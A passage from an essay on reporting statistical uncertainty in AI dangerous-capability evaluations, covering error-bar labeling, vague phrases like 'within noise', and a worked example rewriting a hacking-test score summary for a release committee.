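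Two charts that look identical can give strong or weak evidence of a difference between two models, depending on whether the error bars show 95% intervals or one standard error. Suppose two independent scores have equal standard errors, and their error bars just touch. If the bars show 95% intervals, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, which is strong evidence. If they show one standard error, it is about 0.16, which is weak evidence.

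Arawjo gives several examples of unclear labels. Scale AI, a company that publishes model rankings, gives averages plus or minus an unexplained number. Anthropic labelled some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. The words "within problems" suggest that Anthropic resampled the attempts but not the problems. If so, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems and could be far too narrow, like the attempts-only intervals that D'Oro and colleagues tested. The only report Arawjo came across that plotted 95% intervals was METR's on time horizons, though he found the bars almost too faint to see.

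He advises plotting 95% intervals and always labeling them. This is a clear improvement, but readers who compare models by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap will still miss many real differences, as he acknowledges in a footnote. A developer that wants to show a change should plot the interval for the change itself.

Even a correctly labelled error bar can mislead readers of a bar chart. Arawjo describes experiments by Correll and Gleicher, published in 2014 as *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, in which people judged values inside the coloured bar to be more likely than values beyond its end, even when both were equally far from the estimate. On a chart of dangerous capabilities, the coloured bar covers the lower scores, so this bias would make a model look safer than it is.

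The other problem is the "cliff effect", in which people treat values within the interval as possible and values outside it as impossible. If a threshold is 56% and the interval ends at 55%, a committee might conclude that the model is safely below the threshold, although the evidence would be almost the same if the interval ended at 57%.

Correll and Gleicher found that people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, which show the 95% interval in solid colour and fade out beyond it. Arawjo suggests a version for AI tests that fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. This version suits small tests because a developer can compute all three intervals with a method that works for small samples, such as Wilson's.

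These experiments tested how accurately people read charts, not whether stating a range makes them trust the source less. Some readers may well take a wide range as a sign of sloppy testing, but leaving it out can also reduce trust later. For example, the two published success rates for Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks differ by more than 4 percentage points, and a reader who took the first as exact might suspect a mistake.

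### "Within noise"

Developers often describe a small difference as "within noise". The phrase can mean that the difference is smaller than one standard error, that it is smaller than two, or that two intervals overlap. It also doesn't indicate how large a real change the noise could hide.

A committee that reads only that a score difference is "within noise" can't tell how large the true difference could be. Suppose a new model scores 3 points higher than the old one on a hacking test. If the difference has a standard error of 2 points, its 95% interval runs from −1 to +7 points. If the standard error is 10 points, the interval runs from −17 to +23. The rise is within noise in both cases, but only the narrower interval rules out a 10-point rise.

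Anthropic did better than this when it compared its Terminal-Bench-Science scores with the public leaderboard, because it gave each model's standard error alongside the phrase. It could also have given an interval for each difference. Adding that interval would fix the same weakness in "comparable", "similar" and "no meaningful change".

### Rewriting a misleading line

Suppose a release committee receives a summary with the line "Cyber score rose from 25% to 40%." The developer ran both models once on the same 40 private hacking challenges, with the same tools. The new model solved ten challenges that the old one had failed, and failed four that the old one had solved. Before the test, the developer had set its threshold at half of all challenges of this kind. A fuller entry could look like this:

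| What the committee needs | Entry |
|---|---|
| New model | 16 of 40 solved (40%), 95% interval 26% to 55% |
| Old model | 10 of 40 solved (25%), 95% interval 14% to 40% |
| Change | Up 15 points, 95% interval −3 to +33 |
| Gains and losses | 10 challenges gained, 4 lost |
| Amount of testing | 40 challenges, one attempt at each by both models |
| What the intervals cover | The choice of challenges and luck in the attempts |
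| Smallest detectable change | About 26 points, with an 80% chance of detection |
| Threshold of 50% | Inconclusive. By one-sided 95% bounds, 14 or fewer solved would have ruled it out, and 26 or more would have ruled it in |

Under the table, the developer should explain the result in plain language:

> The new model solved more challenges than the old one, but the test is too small to show whether it is much better at hacking or no better at all. The test does not rule out that the new model can solve half of all challenges like these.

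A separate statement should list what the intervals leave out and, where possible, the direction of each error:

> The testers used one prompt and one set of tools and did not fine-tune the model, so a determined attacker could probably get a higher score. Three challenges resemble published ones, which may have raised the score. The challenges had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded network.

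This statement has to be separate because no calculation on the 40 results would reveal these errors. Machine settings also belong on the list, since they alone changed a coding score by 6 points in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*. Batalis asks what the developer measured and which claims those measurements support. The table answers the first question, and the two passages below it answer the second.

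The original line could have misled the committee by presenting the rise as established, when two equally able models would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time. It could also have misled them by leaving out the threshold, which matters more for the decision. If every true solve rate was equally likely before the test, there is about an 11% chance that the new model can solve more than half of such challenges. For a model that solved 10 of 40, the chance would be about 0.1%.

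A committee that considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore add safeguards at this score, even though the rise is not statistically significant. If the committee had heard only that the change was "within noise", it would probably have done nothing.

The entry also shows the committee what further testing it could request. More attempts at the same challenges would show whether the four losses were luck, while new challenges would do more to narrow the interval around the 40%.

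### Does the detail bury the message?

The replacement has a table and two paragraphs, while the original line had seven words. A committee with 20 such entries might read none of them closely. Busy people need a conclusion, and a developer could hide a worrying result in the middle of a long, careful report.

That is a good argument for giving full entries only to the tests that the decision depends on. STREAM allows this. A developer gets full credit on the criterion about what a test can show by stating that the test contributes little to the safety assessment. Another criterion is that the developer explain how much each piece of evidence contributed. In STREAM's example, a trial with novices is the primary evidence, and the multiple-choice questions in WMDP are supporting evidence. If Anthropic had ranked its tests this way for Sonnet 4, readers would have known which thresholds to examine.

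A report can also give different readers different amounts of detail. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format with separate reader modes. A board member could see the plain-language interpretation and the threshold result, while a regulator's statistician could open the item-level results and check the intervals.

Wide intervals may give people an excuse to believe what they like. If the range is 26% to 55%, someone who wants to release the model can point to the lower end, and someone who wants to delay it can point to the upper end. The developer can prevent this by choosing in advance which end the decision will use. For a claim that the model is safe, it has to be the upper end.

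The time decision-makers have to read a report matters as well as its length. STREAM asks developers to report how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before release. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI released the model, although it had sent preliminary findings earlier. A committee with so little time is especially likely to rely on the summary, so the summary has to include the uncertainty.

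A result and its uncertainty can fit on one line of a slide: "Solved 16 of 40 hacking challenges (95% interval 26% to 55%); 50% threshold not ruled out."
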